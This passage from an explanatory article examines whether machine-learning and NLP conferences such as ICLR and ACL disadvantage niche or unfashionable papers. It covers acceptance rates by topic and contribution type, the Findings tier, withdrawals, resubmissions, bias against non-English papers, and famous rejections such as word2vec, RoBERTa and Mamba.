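Among papers rated 5.0, ICLR accepted those in the five topics with the highest acceptance rates eight times as often as those in the five with the lowest. Xu and colleagues warn that this is the largest ratio they found, not a typical one. Luck alone would produce a gap, because the ratio compares the extremes of 55 topics with only about 80 papers each. If every paper rated 5.0 had a 29.6% chance of acceptance, the top five topics would still average about 39% and the bottom five about 21%.

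The table also combines six years in which the same rating meant different things. Scores fell sharply in 2026, so a 5.0 was a good score that year but a mediocre one the year before. Suppose a paper rated 5.0 had a 10% chance of acceptance in an earlier year and a 60% chance in 2026. If a topic had four-fifths of its 5.0-rated papers in 2026 and the rest in the earlier year, 50% of them would be accepted. A topic with the proportions reversed would have a rate of 20%, even if ICLR treated the two topics identically in both years. New topics have most of their papers in recent years, so combining the years makes them look favoured.

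Within 2026 alone, the differences were much smaller. Xu and colleagues compared every pair among 47 topics at a rating of about 5.0 and found a median gap of 6.18 percentage points. Some of that gap is also luck. If each topic had 100 papers at that rating, each with an even chance of acceptance, two topics would typically differ by about five points by luck alone.

Xu and colleagues predicted each decision from the paper's score and year, then tested whether adding the 146 topics improved the predictions. If topic made no difference, the test statistic would average 146, and it would be as high as the observed 180.4 about one time in 36. So topic probably carries some information about the decision beyond the score, but not much.

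Area chairs may have good reasons to treat equal scores differently. Reviewers in one field may be harsher, in which case a 5 from them indicates a better paper than a 5 elsewhere. Xu and colleagues rescaled the ratings so that every area had the same average and spread, and 79% of the differences in acceptance remained, so a simple difference in harshness can't explain most of them. They also found no sign that acceptance fell furthest in the areas that grew fastest, as it might if growth brought in weak papers. But with only 21 areas, they could have detected only a strong relationship.

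A bigger problem is that comparing papers with equal scores misses any dislike already reflected in the scores. If three bored reviewers each take a fraction of a point off a paper and it drops into a lower score band, the comparison shows no penalty, even if their boredom led to its rejection.

After adjusting for the year, Xu and colleagues found an average score of 4.49 in the 20 topics with the lowest acceptance rates and 5.11 in the 20 with the highest. Much of the gap between topics therefore arises before an area chair makes a decision. Reviewers may have disliked the lower-scoring topics, or the papers on them may have been worse. Overall acceptance rates combine both effects, and comparing papers with equal scores largely removes both, so neither method can show how much of the gap comes from reviewers' taste. Equal scores also don't guarantee equal quality, because Arbuzov and colleagues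 found that individual ratings are noisy.

### Fashionable topics and rare ones

Xu and colleagues also compared ten new topics that were growing fast with ten established topics that had nearly stopped growing. A new topic had at most five papers in 2023 and at least 50 in 2026. In 2026 the new topics had an average acceptance rate of 32.5% and the established ones 24.6%, compared with 28.5% for the conference as a whole. A year earlier the averages were 40.5% and 27.5%, so the gap shrank from 13.0 points to 7.9. (The paper's text puts the 2025 gap at 16.0 points, which does not match its own averages.)

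Seven of the twenty topics show how much the averages conceal.

| Topic | Group | Papers in 2025 | Papers in 2026 | Accepted in 2025 | Accepted in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test-time scaling | New | 34 | 323 | 55.9% | 37.5% |
| Hallucination mitigation | New | 39 | 108 | 41.0% | 28.7% |
| Language-model agents | New | 107 | 318 | 29.9% | 26.1% |
| Graph neural networks | Established | 416 | 444 | 28.6% | 19.8% |
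| Gradient descent | Established | 261 | 275 | 36.4% | 34.9% |
| Bandits | Established | 70 | 76 | 34.3% | 32.9% |
| Active learning | Established | 56 | 60 | 17.9% | 15.0% |

A rare topic can have a much higher acceptance rate than a common one. Graph neural networks, which process data made of connections, such as molecules or social networks, had more papers than any other topic in either group, but ICLR accepted fewer than one in five of them in 2026. With so many papers, the topic is hardly niche, though it may be unfashionable. Test-time scaling, which lets a model compute for longer before it answers, had only 34 papers in 2025, and ICLR accepted 19 of them.

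Bandits, the mathematics of choosing repeatedly between options whose rewards are unknown, did better than the conference average in both years. Active learning, in which a program chooses which examples people should label, did far worse. Both are small, established topics with almost the same number of papers, so neither size nor age can explain the difference.

A subject's acceptance rate can also change quickly. Wang, Peng and colleagues (2021), in *What Have We Learned from OpenReview?*, sorted the 2,558 submissions to ICLR 2020 into 99 overlapping clusters. Graph neural networks were then a popular subject, and ICLR accepted 26.7% of the papers in that cluster, almost the same as its overall rate of 26.5%. In Xu and colleagues' data, the acceptance rate for the broader area of graph and geometry learning fell from 4.9 points above the conference average in 2024 to 5.9 points below it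 in 2026. A lasting dislike of the subject could not explain that change. Reviewers may have grown tired of it, or the strongest researchers may have moved to other subjects.

Wang and colleagues reported an even wider range of acceptance rates than Xu and colleagues did, from 10.5% for a cluster on few-shot learning (learning from a handful of examples) to 53.3% for one on a type of attack against neural networks. But many of the 99 clusters were tiny. Those rates would fit 2 acceptances out of 19 papers and 8 out of 15, and with so many clusters, chance could easily produce both.

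The comparison of new and established topics also has a hindsight problem, because Xu and colleagues picked the new topics knowing that they had grown. If a topic appeared in 2023 and its first papers were all rejected, researchers might have abandoned it before it reached 50 papers. High acceptance in 2025 may also have attracted some of the authors who submitted in 2026. Somebody who chose an obscure subject in 2024 could not know whether it would grow as test-time scaling did. Authors who complain about niche topics are more likely to have worked on subjects that never grew, and the comparison leaves them out.

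The reviewers' ratings make the shrinking gap harder to interpret. In 2025 the new topics had a higher median rating than the established ones, 5.46 against 4.97, so their higher acceptance rate is unsurprising. In 2026 the medians were almost the same, at 4.29 and 4.22, but the new topics' acceptance rate was still 7.9 points higher. Area chairs may have favoured the new topics that year, or the new topics may have had more papers with very high ratings, which a median would not show.

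### Types of contribution at ACL 2023

The best evidence on papers with an unusual type of contribution comes from ACL 2023. Rogers and colleagues had records of 3,847 papers that received full reviews and a final decision, and ACL accepted 46.92% of them for the main conference or Findings. The paper counts below are calculated from the percentages Rogers and colleagues published.

| Contribution type | Papers | Accepted |
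|---|---|---|
| Reproduction of earlier work | 80 | 66.25% |
| Theory | 146 | 56.85% |
| Software and pre-trained models | 467 | 56.75% |
| Position papers | 99 | 53.54% |
| Efficiency | 370 | 50.27% |
| Data resources | 731 | 49.25% |
| Engineering experiments | 2,366 | 46.66% |
| Surveys | 63 | 44.44% |

ACL accepted engineering experiments, which include most attempts to beat the state of the art, slightly less often than nearly every rarer type of paper. The shortcut view predicts the opposite. Efficiency papers often give up some accuracy to save computing power, like the student's program for cheap phones, and ACL accepted them slightly more often than average. It also accepted data resources slightly more often than average, although Rogers and Augenstein had written three years earlier that reviewers routinely rejected them just for being resources.

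Several of the groups are small, so their acceptance rates are uncertain. ACL accepted 53 of the 80 reproduction papers, but the underlying rate could be from about 55% to 76%. Even the bottom of that range is well above the average. For surveys, the range is about 33% to 57%, so they may not be at any disadvantage. In a statistical model that accounted for several features of each paper, Rogers and colleagues found significant advantages for reproductions, theory and software, but not for efficiency or data resources.

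The types also overlap, because authors could tick more than one. The shares add up to 166%, so the average paper had about 1.7 types. A "theory" paper may also have presented a more accurate classifier, and a paper in the software row may have been an ordinary engineering experiment whose authors released their code. The figures show that reviewers did not punish authors for including these contributions, but not how a paper with only a theory or a replication would have done.

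The model was also very bad at predicting what happened to individual papers. Rogers and colleagues measured its fit with McFadden's pseudo-R², which compares a model with one that ignores every feature of the paper:

pseudo-R² = 1 − (log-likelihood of the model / log-likelihood of the model with no features)

A value of 0 means the features do not help at all. Their model scored about 0.01, while a model that used review scores and chairs' recommendations scored 0.777. On papers held back for testing, the first model correctly predicted whether a paper would be rejected, accepted to Findings or accepted to the main conference 52% of the time. ACL had rejected 53% of the papers, so guessing "rejected" every time would have done about as well.

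The advantage for reproductions could be real despite the poor fit. Reproductions made up only 2% of papers, so even a 20-point advantage does little to improve guesses about all 3,847. Still, the poor fit means that authors should not expect much from changing a paper's label. People who choose to write replications may also be unusually careful, in which case their papers would have done well under any label.

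ACL 2023 was unusual because the organisers matched papers with reviewers partly by type of contribution. Xu and colleagues describe the results as reversing an earlier disadvantage, but there is no earlier figure to compare them with, because Rogers and Augenstein gave no acceptance rates by contribution type when they complained of that disadvantage in 2020. No later report from ACL, EMNLP or ACL Rolling Review seems to have repeated the breakdown. For its 2025 meeting, ACL (2025) reported more than 8,300 submissions, of which 1,699 reached the main conference and 1,392 reached Findings, but these totals don't show whether replications still do well.

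### Small tracks at ACL 2023

Rogers and colleagues also published acceptance rates for each track, which give some idea of how papers on rare topics did. ACL accepted about 52% of the 237 direct submissions to the six smallest tracks, which included phonology and linguistic diversity, and 44% of the 1,680 to the six largest. The main conference accepted nearly the same share from each group, 24% from the small tracks and 25% from the large ones, so the small tracks' whole advantage came from Findings.

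That near-equality was partly deliberate, because each track had its own quota and a paper on phonology competed mostly with other papers on phonology. The quota would have protected the best of those papers even if every reviewer at ACL had found phonology dull. ICLR evidently does not equalise acceptance rates across topics, since they differ so much. The contrast between the two conferences may therefore come partly from how they allocate places rather than from what their reviewers like.

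A track is still a broad category. A paper on predicting honey yields would probably have gone to the applications track, the largest of all, and readers could not tell from the track figures whether reviewers marked it down.

### Papers on languages other than English

Rogers and colleagues found no significant relationship between acceptance and whether a paper studied a language other than English. But their data included only about 390 such papers, judging by the number of reviews. If ACL had accepted 42% of them and 47% of the rest, the difference would have been statistically significant only about half the time. The organisers had also arranged for 64% of the reviews of these papers to come from someone who knew the language, which may have reduced any gap.

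Reviewers' comments suggest that the penalty is real. In *Are Non-English Papers Reviewed Fairly?*, Barkhordar, Safa and colleagues (2026) studied 15,645 reviews from NLP conferences between 2023 and 2025. Experts first labelled 529 passages. Unlike the LazyReview labellers, they had the full paper, so they could check whether a request for tests in another language matched the paper's claims. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the language model that agreed most closely with the experts, then labelled the whole collection from each paper's title, abstract and reviews.

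It found biased comments in 14.8% of reviews of papers on a single language other than English and in 0.4% of reviews of papers on English. Some of the bias was favorable. Of 676 reviews in the first group, 71 marked a paper down for its language and 31 praised it merely for studying that language. One reviewer wrote, without discussing the method, that more work on languages with few resources "is always good".

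Some kinds of bias, such as demands to repeat the work in English, can hardly affect a paper on English. A fairer comparison counts only unjustified demands to show that the results hold in other languages, which reviewers could make of any paper. About 45 of the 676 reviews of papers on other languages (6.7%) contained such a demand, compared with about 40 of the 12,125 reviews of papers on English (0.3%). Reviewers were still about 20 times as likely to make this demand of a paper on another language.

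Barkhordar and colleagues found negative bias about language in 2.2% of reviews of papers that offered data or benchmarks, and 0.7% of reviews of papers that offered new models. A dataset has to be in some language, whereas authors can present a new model with little emphasis on its language. A paper that introduces a Yoruba dataset may therefore receive more biased remarks about language than one that introduces a new kind of network and tests it on Yoruba.

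These comments are compatible with the lack of a gap in acceptance rates at ACL 2023. If one review in ten contains such a hostile remark, about 27% of papers with three reviews will get at least one. If a remark like this lowered a paper's chance of acceptance by ten percentage points, the acceptance rate for all papers on other languages would fall by only about three points, too little to detect in the ACL data. The true effect could be larger than the comments suggest, because most of the public reviews are of accepted papers, and any paper that reviewers rejected for its language is likely to be missing.

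### Claims to beat the state of the art

The results so far concern a paper's topic or what it contributes. There is little evidence on the original complaint, that reviewers reject papers for failing to beat the state of the art. No published study seems to have isolated the effect of a benchmark claim on acceptance.

*Position*, the 2026 paper on state-of-the-art claims, counted how many accepted papers use the phrase "state-of-the-art" in their abstracts. Between 2021 and 2025, the share often exceeded 30% at major conferences. If it was not far above 30%, most accepted papers did not use the phrase, which would be hard to reconcile with a general rule of "reject if not SOTA" unless many authors leave their best results out of the abstract.

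But a count of accepted papers cannot show whether the claim helps without a count of the rejected papers that also made it. Suppose that a conference accepts 30% of submissions and that 30% of its accepted papers make the claim. If only 15% of the rejected papers made it, then the conference accepted about 46% of the papers with the claim and 26% of those without it. If 35% of the rejected papers made it, the figures would be 27% and 32%, so papers with the claim would have been accepted less often.

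An older study did include rejected papers. Kang, Ammar and colleagues (2018), in *A Dataset of Peer Reviews (PeerRead)*, trained simple programs to predict whether ICLR 2017 had accepted a paper. The best was right 65.3% of the time, compared with 57.6% for always guessing rejection. Whether the abstract contained "state of the art" was among its most useful features. However, the dataset had only 427 papers, of which about 21 were set aside for testing, so one or two papers could change which features looked useful. The result also doesn't show that the phrase was associated with acceptance, since a phrase associated with rejection would improve the predictions just as much.

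Kang and colleagues also looked at 275 reviews from ACL 2017, in which reviewers scored separate aspects of each paper. The score for "meaningful comparison" had a correlation of only 0.15 with the overall recommendation, compared with 0.59 for substance (how much work the paper contained) and 0.42 for clarity. This suggests that reviewers cared more about the amount of work than about how it compared with earlier methods. But authors and reviewers had volunteered to share these reviews, and ACL had accepted almost two-thirds of the papers, so the sample contains few of the rejections that matter most here.

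Wang and colleagues addressed the question more directly, using ICLR reviews from 2017 to 2020. They trained a program to label sentences about a paper's novelty, motivation, experiments, related work and presentation as positive, negative or neutral. They then predicted each review's score from these labels and the reviewer's confidence, and removed one factor at a time to see how much worse the predictions became. The average squared error was 0.24 with all factors included. It rose to 0.86 without the remarks on experiments and 0.77 without those on novelty, but only to about 0.34 when any one of the other three kinds of remark was removed.

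So reviewers' comments on experiments are closely tied to their scores. But the program counted any sentence with words such as "results", "data" or "evaluation" as a comment on experiments, so the count includes complaints about careless tests and tiny datasets as well as missed benchmark records. Wang and colleagues also found that reviews with scores above 6 often criticised the experiments but rarely the novelty. Many reviewers evidently think the authors can fix gaps in the experiments, and recommend the paper anyway.

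Newer work has improved the predictions without answering the question. *PaperScorer* (2026) is a model trained on ICLR papers and decisions. Given only the paper, it predicted the decision correctly 68.3% of the time from page images and 66.0% from text, on a test where guessing would be right about half the time. Those accuracies don't show whether it relies on topic, benchmark results or the quality of the figures. Jung and colleagues studied ICLR from 2017 to 2025 using interpretable features, such as submission date. ICLR accepted 44.0% of papers submitted at least a week before the deadline, compared with 38.9% overall. Their features did not include whether a paper claimed the best result on a benchmark.

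Even a large study of real papers would have trouble separating the effect of a paper's claim from the effect of the work behind it. A method that comes first on a benchmark may also be better than its rivals in other ways, and its authors may have had more time and computing power. An experiment could avoid this problem by showing reviewers two versions of one paper that differ only in whether the method comes first or second on the benchmark. If the paper claimed only that its method was the best for a cheap phone, and reviewers still gave the second-place version lower scores, they would be using benchmark rank as a shortcut.

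### Novelty in other sciences

Studies of a related question, whether journals accept novel papers less often, have reached conflicting results. *Bias Against Novelty in Science* (Wang, Veugelers and Stephan, 2017) treated a paper as novel if it cited a combination of journals that no earlier paper had cited together, and found that such papers tended to appear in less prestigious journals. The study covered only published papers, so it could not show whether more prestigious journals had rejected these papers or never received them. *Is Novel Research Worth Doing?* (Teplitskiy et al., 2022) used records of both accepted and rejected submissions to 49 biology and physics journals. It found that those journals accepted papers with unusual combinations of references more often than other papers.

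Both studies measured how unusual a paper's combination of sources was, which differs from every sense of "niche" used for conference papers. A replication of a leading NLP result and a paper on a standard classifier trained on Yoruba would probably both cite the usual NLP conferences, so they would score as conventional on either study's measure. A paper that cited both beekeeping journals and machine-learning conferences might score as highly novel, even if its method was ten years old.

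## Where niche and rejected papers are published

A paper not accepted to the main conference can still be published in several other places, from the second tier of the same conference to a journal with no submission deadlines. If reviewers persistently dislike niche work, sound niche papers would tend to end up in the less prestigious of these venues.

### Findings

The chairs of EMNLP 2020 created Findings, a second tier of acceptance that ACL also uses. They announced that it would have "no requirement for high perceived impact" and would therefore be open to solid work in untrendy areas (quoted in Artzi, 2020, *EMNLP Findings*). Reviewers still had to agree that a paper was original, well written and methodologically sound. The chairs adapted these criteria from PLoS One, a journal that publishes sound research regardless of its likely importance. That year, EMNLP accepted 22.4% of submissions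 for the main conference and another 15.5% for Findings, so about two in five accepted papers went to Findings.

The chairs also described papers that they thought belonged in Findings. Some were contributions to a narrow subfield that would matter only to a small community. Others improved on the state of the art in one focused task but had few insights for anyone else. The chairs evidently didn't think a benchmark record was enough to earn a place in EMNLP's main conference.

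Artzi, an NLP researcher, wrote an open letter to the chairs after students asked how the plan would affect their choice of topics. Artzi did not mind having a place to publish solid but unexciting papers, but objected to telling reviewers that narrow work belongs there. EMNLP already accepted some narrow papers for the main conference, and a reviewer who had read the announcement might now give such papers lower scores. Nobody could measure this effect, since a reviewer can lower a score for this reason without saying so. Artzi also pointed out that a subject that looks narrow today may become a field of its own.

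Rogers and Augenstein also feared that some reviewers would give untrendy work lower scores to nudge it towards Findings, even if the review form never asked which tier a paper should go to. Their own paper was about peer review, an unfashionable subject, and it appeared in Findings.

The chairs replied that many niche papers would still get into the main conference, and that Findings would take borderline papers they would otherwise have rejected. They promised to choose the main programme before considering the remaining papers for Findings. But this order protects a niche paper only if reviewers score it as they would have without Findings. Suppose three reviewers would have given the collection of Estonian parish records just enough points for the main conference, but one takes a point off because Findings seems the natural place for it. The paper would then miss the main conference even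 though the chairs had kept their promise.

They also promised guidance for reviewers. Artzi doubted that busy reviewers would read it, and suggested leaving the Findings selection to area chairs. The top quarter of papers would be accepted to the main conference as before, and area chairs would choose valid but unexciting papers from the next quarter for Findings. They would discuss Findings with reviewers only after settling the recommendation for the main conference.

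Rogers and Augenstein also had longer-term worries. University rankings would always treat Findings as second-rate, which could harm the careers of people who work on untrendy subjects. Authors might publish a paper as it stood instead of improving it. Researchers whose unusual work is absorbed by a second tier are also less likely to found a rival conference, as Church and others did with EMNLP. Rogers and Augenstein think that EMNLP would probably not exist if ACL had created Findings in 1996. That is speculation, but it points to a harm that would never appear in acceptance rates.

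### How ACL 2023 divided its accepted papers

If Findings draws niche work away from the main conference, the share of accepted papers published in Findings should vary by track. The counts below are calculated from the percentages that Rogers and colleagues published for ACL 2023, and cover only direct submissions.

| Track | Submitted | Main conference | Findings | Share of accepted papers in the main conference |
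|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence-level semantics | 81 | 22 | 9 | 71% |
| Phonology, morphology and word segmentation | 21 | 6 | 4 | 60% |
| Large language models | 252 | 71 | 53 | 57% |
| Machine learning for NLP | 313 | 66 | 73 | 47% |
| Multilingualism and cross-lingual NLP | 85 | 17 | 26 | 40% |
| Discourse and pragmatics | 52 | 11 | 18 | 38% |
| Sentiment analysis, style and argument mining | 107 | 19 | 33 | 37% |

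ACL accepted 49.2% of papers on large language models and 50.6% of those on multilingual work, but 57% of the accepted papers on large language models went to the main conference, compared with 40% of the accepted papers on multilingual work. Total acceptance rates therefore don't show the disadvantage for multilingual papers.

The pair is weak evidence, though. If the two tracks had the same split, a gap this large would still appear about one time in twenty. ACL had 26 tracks, which make 325 possible pairs, so chance alone could produce around 15 gaps as convincing as this one, and anyone searching the table for an example will find one. The numbers are also small. If four of the multilingual papers had gone to the main conference instead of Findings, their share would have been 49%.

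The other rows also show no simple link between how niche a topic is and where its papers are published. Phonology was one of the smallest tracks, and most of its accepted papers went to the main conference. Sentiment analysis, which includes the popular problem of sorting product reviews, had the lowest share of accepted papers in the main conference.

A low share in the last column could also mean that multilingual papers that belonged in the main conference went to Findings instead. ACL accepted 20.0% of the multilingual track's submissions for the main conference, and at the rate for large language models it would have accepted 24 papers instead of 17. Or the low share could mean that Findings accepted multilingual papers that ACL would otherwise have rejected, as the EMNLP chairs said would happen. To tell these explanations apart, one would have to compare how often the main conference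 accepted multilingual papers before and after Findings began, but these figures cover only 2023.

A paper can excite its reviewers and still be placed in Findings. About half of the Findings papers at ACL 2023 had favourable excitement scores from most of their reviewers, but the main conference's quota left no room for some papers that reviewers liked.

### Withdrawal after low scores

Authors withdraw many papers before a conference decides whether to accept them. Arbuzov and colleagues found that authors withdrew 20.9% of the reviewed papers at ICLR 2023, 21.5% in 2024 and 25.2% in 2025. Most of these authors had seen low scores. In 2025, authors withdrew 56% of the papers in the lowest-scoring tenth and 0.5% of those in the highest-scoring tenth.

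About two-thirds of the withdrawals in 2023 came within fifteen days of the reviews being released. Some authors may have given up too early, since ICLR reviewers raise scores far more often than they lower them. But an author with three low scores has little to gain from weeks of argument and can use the time to prepare the paper for another conference.

Arbuzov and colleagues estimated that about 9% of the papers withdrawn in 2025, or some 256 papers, were in the top quarter by quality, and another 19% were in the second quarter. The estimate assumes that authors considered only their average score when deciding whether to withdraw. The model treats reviewers' shared taste as part of quality, so the 256 would not include a good paper on a subject that all reviewers dislike.

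Withdrawals can also hide a penalty on niche papers. Suppose a conference receives 100 mainstream papers and 100 equally good niche ones, and the niche papers get slightly lower scores. Authors withdraw 20 mainstream papers, and the conference accepts 32 of the remaining 80. They withdraw 40 niche papers, and it accepts 24 of the remaining 60. Both groups have a 40% acceptance rate among papers that reached a decision, but the conference accepted a quarter fewer niche papers than mainstream ones.

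Submissions dropping out during review probably did not distort the ACL 2023 figures on contribution types much. Of the 4,069 direct submissions that received reviews, 3,847 completed full review and received a decision, so only about 5% dropped out.

An acceptance rate can depend a lot on which authors choose to submit. The main conference at ACL 2023 accepted 42.3% of the 305 papers submitted through ACL Rolling Review, about twice its rate for direct submissions. Authors using ACL Rolling Review saw their reviews before deciding whether to submit to the conference, so those with bad reviews could hold their papers back. If authors with niche papers give up more readily, the niche papers that are still submitted will look unusually successful.

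### Trying another conference

Most authors can resubmit a paper after it is rejected or they withdraw it. Of the 4,559 direct submissions to ACL 2023, 754 had been sent elsewhere before, according to their authors. The largest numbers came from EACL, the ACL's European conference (296), EMNLP (258) and ICLR (103). Some of these papers had not yet been rejected anywhere. ACL's deadline fell shortly before EACL and ICLR announced their decisions, so the chairs let authors submit to both ACL and the other conference, and many withdrew from ACL once they heard from the other conference.

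Previously submitted papers did not do significantly better or worse than new ones at ACL 2023, even though their authors had already had advice from several reviewers. Perhaps revision helps, but papers that have been rejected before are weaker on average, and the two effects roughly cancel. Authors could attach their old reviews, but only 243 submissions included any. Rogers and colleagues took this as a sign that most authors preferred to start again with new reviewers.

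There is some evidence that reviewers score a paper lower when they know it has been rejected elsewhere. *Prior and Prejudice* (Stelmakh, Shah and colleagues, 2020) reports a randomised trial with 133 novice reviewers, mainly master's students and junior doctoral students at leading American universities. The students knew that a good review could earn them a place among the reviewers for ICML 2020, but not that they were in a study of bias. Each reviewed one of 19 papers that no conference or journal had yet accepted. Some students, chosen at random, saw a checklist indicating that a similar conference had rejected the paper. They gave overall scores 0.78 points lower on a ten-point scale than the other students did (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 1.30).

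Experienced reviewers might behave differently, and the trial had no discussion to correct a harsh score. But Stelmakh and colleagues estimate that about 35% of ICML 2020's reviewers were similarly junior. If one of a paper's three reviewers took off 0.78 points, the paper's average score would fall by 0.26.

An earlier rejection gives a reviewer only weak grounds for the lower score, because each NeurIPS committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. If the first committee rejected a paper because its members disliked the topic, a second reviewer who trusts that decision will repeat the mistake even without sharing the dislike.

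Reviewers do not always know a paper's submission history, but some conferences have made it easy to find. ICLR, for example, publishes its reviews. In 2020, NeurIPS required authors resubmitting rejected papers to declare what they had changed, and the AI conference IJCAI required them to include the old reviews before the paper in the submission file.

Resubmission reduces the effect of a small penalty. In the earlier example, a penalty of 0.3 points cut the chance of acceptance for a paper at the cutoff from 50% to 36%. If those chances stay the same at every attempt, 88% of papers without the penalty and 74% of those with it will get in within three attempts. Penalised papers need an average of 2.8 attempts instead of 2. At twenty weeks per attempt, as at NeurIPS 2026, that adds nearly four months, not counting the wait for the next deadline. For a doctoral student close to finishing,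 the delay may matter more than whether the paper is eventually accepted.

Acceptance at a second conference is therefore also weak evidence that the first rejection was bad luck. A niche paper with a 36% chance of acceptance will often get in on its second try even though reviewers at both conferences marked it down.

### Workshops

A workshop is a smaller meeting, usually held alongside a conference, with its own organisers and reviewers. Some exist for kinds of work that reviewers at the main conference tend to reject. The Workshop on Insights from Negative Results in NLP received 35 submissions in its first year, 2020, and accepted 18. One paper described BERT's trouble with unfamiliar words from specialised fields. The workshop also received requests to present 11 Findings papers and granted 5.

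In the open letter about Findings, Artzi asked why NLP needed another place for sound papers when workshops and less selective conferences already published them. Artzi guessed that authors would rather try the next leading conference than settle for a workshop, but might accept a respectable second tier if it let them move on to their next project. Findings would then save reviewers from reading the same papers repeatedly. Rogers and colleagues suspect that Findings has had this effect, since about five in six direct submissions to ACL 2023 were new.

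Counting workshop papers is a poor way to measure how much niche work conferences reject. Machine-learning researchers commonly present an early version at a workshop and submit the full paper to a conference later, so a workshop paper may not have been submitted to a conference yet.

### A journal that does not ask for importance

The journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) accepts submissions year-round. Its reviewers judge whether the evidence supports a paper's claims and whether at least some of the journal's readers would be interested. A paper can meet both criteria without setting a benchmark record or addressing a subject that most of the field cares about.

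TMLR also publishes replications and gives them a reproducibility certification. In one week of May 2026, it certified a re-examination of FairDICE, a method for training programs to balance several goals, and a study of what makes one family of planning systems work (TMLR, 2026).

Until recently, choosing a journal usually meant giving up the attention that comes with a large conference. NeurIPS has a track in which authors present papers that journals have already accepted. In 2025 it had 34 papers, all from two older journals (NeurIPS, 2025). For 2026, NeurIPS (2026) announced 88 papers, 64 of them from TMLR. Under the rules ICLR published for journal papers at the three largest machine-learning conferences, every eligible paper gets a place if its authors ask for one, up to a limit of 150 papers per conference. Papers that extend an earlier conference paper are not eligible.

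TMLR itself selects some of its papers for this route. In May 2026, TMLR (2026) gave its journal-to-conference certification to a paper on translating questions into database queries and another on searching partly structured information. Both later appeared on the NeurIPS list, so they could be presented at NeurIPS without being scored by its reviewers.

The route is still narrow compared with the main programme of NeurIPS, which accepts thousands of papers. It is also open to mainstream work. The 64 papers include one on detecting misogynistic memes and one on compressing neural networks with tropical geometry, an unusual branch of mathematics, but many others are about language models. Readers cannot tell from the list whether an author chose TMLR to avoid a deadline or because several conferences had found the topic uninteresting.

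### Word2vec and ELMo

People who distrust peer review often mention famous papers that a conference once rejected. One such paper introduced word2vec in 2013, a method that turns words into lists of numbers so that words with similar uses get similar lists. Adding and subtracting these lists can solve simple analogies, so "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives a list close to the one for "queen".

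Tomas Mikolov said in a statement quoted by the Czech research institute CIIRC (2023) that ICLR had rejected *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Chen and colleagues, 2013), the paper whose research he led. It appeared as a poster in ICLR's workshop track instead. NeurIPS accepted a follow-up paper the same year. Ten years later, NeurIPS (2023) gave it the Test of Time award and noted that it had more than 40,000 citations.

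Mikolov concluded that reviewers find it hard to predict a paper's influence, and did not blame a demand for benchmark results. However, in the public reviews of the follow-up, one NeurIPS reviewer objected that word2vec had learned from up to 30 times as much text as the methods it beat. The objection was fair, because although word2vec produced better word vectors, a rival method trained on the same text might have matched them. NeurIPS accepted the paper anyway, and another reviewer thought the part on faster training was enough to justify acceptance.

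Rogers and Augenstein describe two papers that won awards at one conference after getting low scores at another. The 2018 paper on ELMo, a method that represents a word with different numbers depending on the sentence it appears in, got low scores from ICLR reviewers and then won an award at NAACL, the ACL's North American conference. NAACL had rejected an older paper by Branavan and colleagues with an average score of 2.3 out of 5, and ACL gave it an award in 2009.

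Rogers and Augenstein do not say what the reviewers of either paper wanted, so neither case is evidence that a missing benchmark result led to its rejection. NAACL and ACL serve much the same community, so a lasting prejudice against the Branavan paper seems unlikely. Its authors may have improved it between the two conferences, or had better luck with reviewers the second time.

### RoBERTa and Mamba

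*RoBERTa* is the strongest counterexample to the idea that reviewers only check benchmark rankings. Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019) repeated the training of Google's language model BERT while varying the settings and the amount of data. They found that Google had trained BERT far too little, and that with better training it could match or beat every model published since. Facebook AI's announcement of *RoBERTa* reported state-of-the-art results on GLUE, a widely used collection of language tests. ICLR 2020 rejected a version of the paper whose abstract included these results.

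RoBERTa was rejected despite setting a benchmark record, so a record is not always enough to satisfy reviewers. Like Musgrave and colleagues' study of metric learning, it was also a useful check on other people's claims. But it was presented as a replication study and offered better settings for an existing model, which may have counted against it with reviewers who wanted a new method. Hasty complaints about novelty were common in the reviews that Purkayastha and colleagues studied.

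Mamba fits the popular complaint better. It is an alternative to the transformer, the type of network behind most large language models. Doubling the length of a text about doubles the computation Mamba needs, while the main operation in a standard transformer needs about four times as much. A forum user called river summarised the reviews and the argument that followed in *The Rejection of The Mamba Paper at ICLR 2024*.

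According to river, the reviewers wanted comparisons with earlier efficient models, especially H3, which had inspired part of Mamba's design and had better published results on one text collection. They asked for results on Long Range Arena, a standard benchmark for long sequences, and on a practical task such as summarising long documents. They also pointed out that the paper reported speed but not memory use.

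Some of these requests were justified because the results could have damaged a claim. The paper claimed state-of-the-art results, so a loss to H3 would have mattered. High memory use would have weakened the case that Mamba was efficient. The request for Long Range Arena results is harder to defend. Some researchers replied that Mamba had already handled far longer sequences than the benchmark contains, and that success on its simple tasks would add little. A bad result might still have shown a weakness on certain kinds of sequence, but it would not have invalidated the results on language.

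Mamba outperformed H3 in a comparison its authors ran during the review period, but ICLR still rejected the paper. Some commenters blamed one strict reviewer and an area chair who agreed, while others found the experiments thin and were not surprised. The Conference on Language Modeling accepted the paper later in 2024. ICLR's rejection may have been due to excessive benchmark demands or a need for more evidence, or the paper may have been another borderline case that a different committee would have accepted.

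### Why famous rejections cannot give an error rate

These stories cannot show how often reviewers reject important work. Suppose a conference accepts 2,500 of 10,000 papers, and 100 of the 10,000 later become famous. Very good reviewers might accept 90 of those 100 and reject 10. Reviewers who choose at random would accept about 25 and reject about 75. Both cases would supply four stories about famous rejections, so telling them apart requires also counting the famous papers that the conference accepted.

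Later fame is also a questionable measure of whether a rejection was wrong. Reviewers judge the version in front of them, and Mamba added an important comparison only after the reviews came in. Some of a paper's success may also come from things outside it. For example, Mikolov thought that releasing word2vec's code had been very important, and a reviewer in early 2013 could not have known how many people would use it.

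The larger problem for niche authors is that none of these four papers was obscure. They were about word meanings and language models, two of the busiest subjects in the field. Word2vec came from Google and RoBERTa from Facebook, and researchers read and used both without waiting for a conference to accept them.

A good paper on historical spelling has no such audience. If reviewers reject it three times, its author may move to another subject, and the paper will not appear on lists of well-known mistaken rejections. To find such cases, researchers would have to track every paper that a conference rejected or that was withdrawn in one year, including those that never appeared anywhere. They would also need specialists to judge the papers, because citation counts would understate the importance of a result that transforms a field of fifty people.

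## Whether changing the review rules changes the outcome

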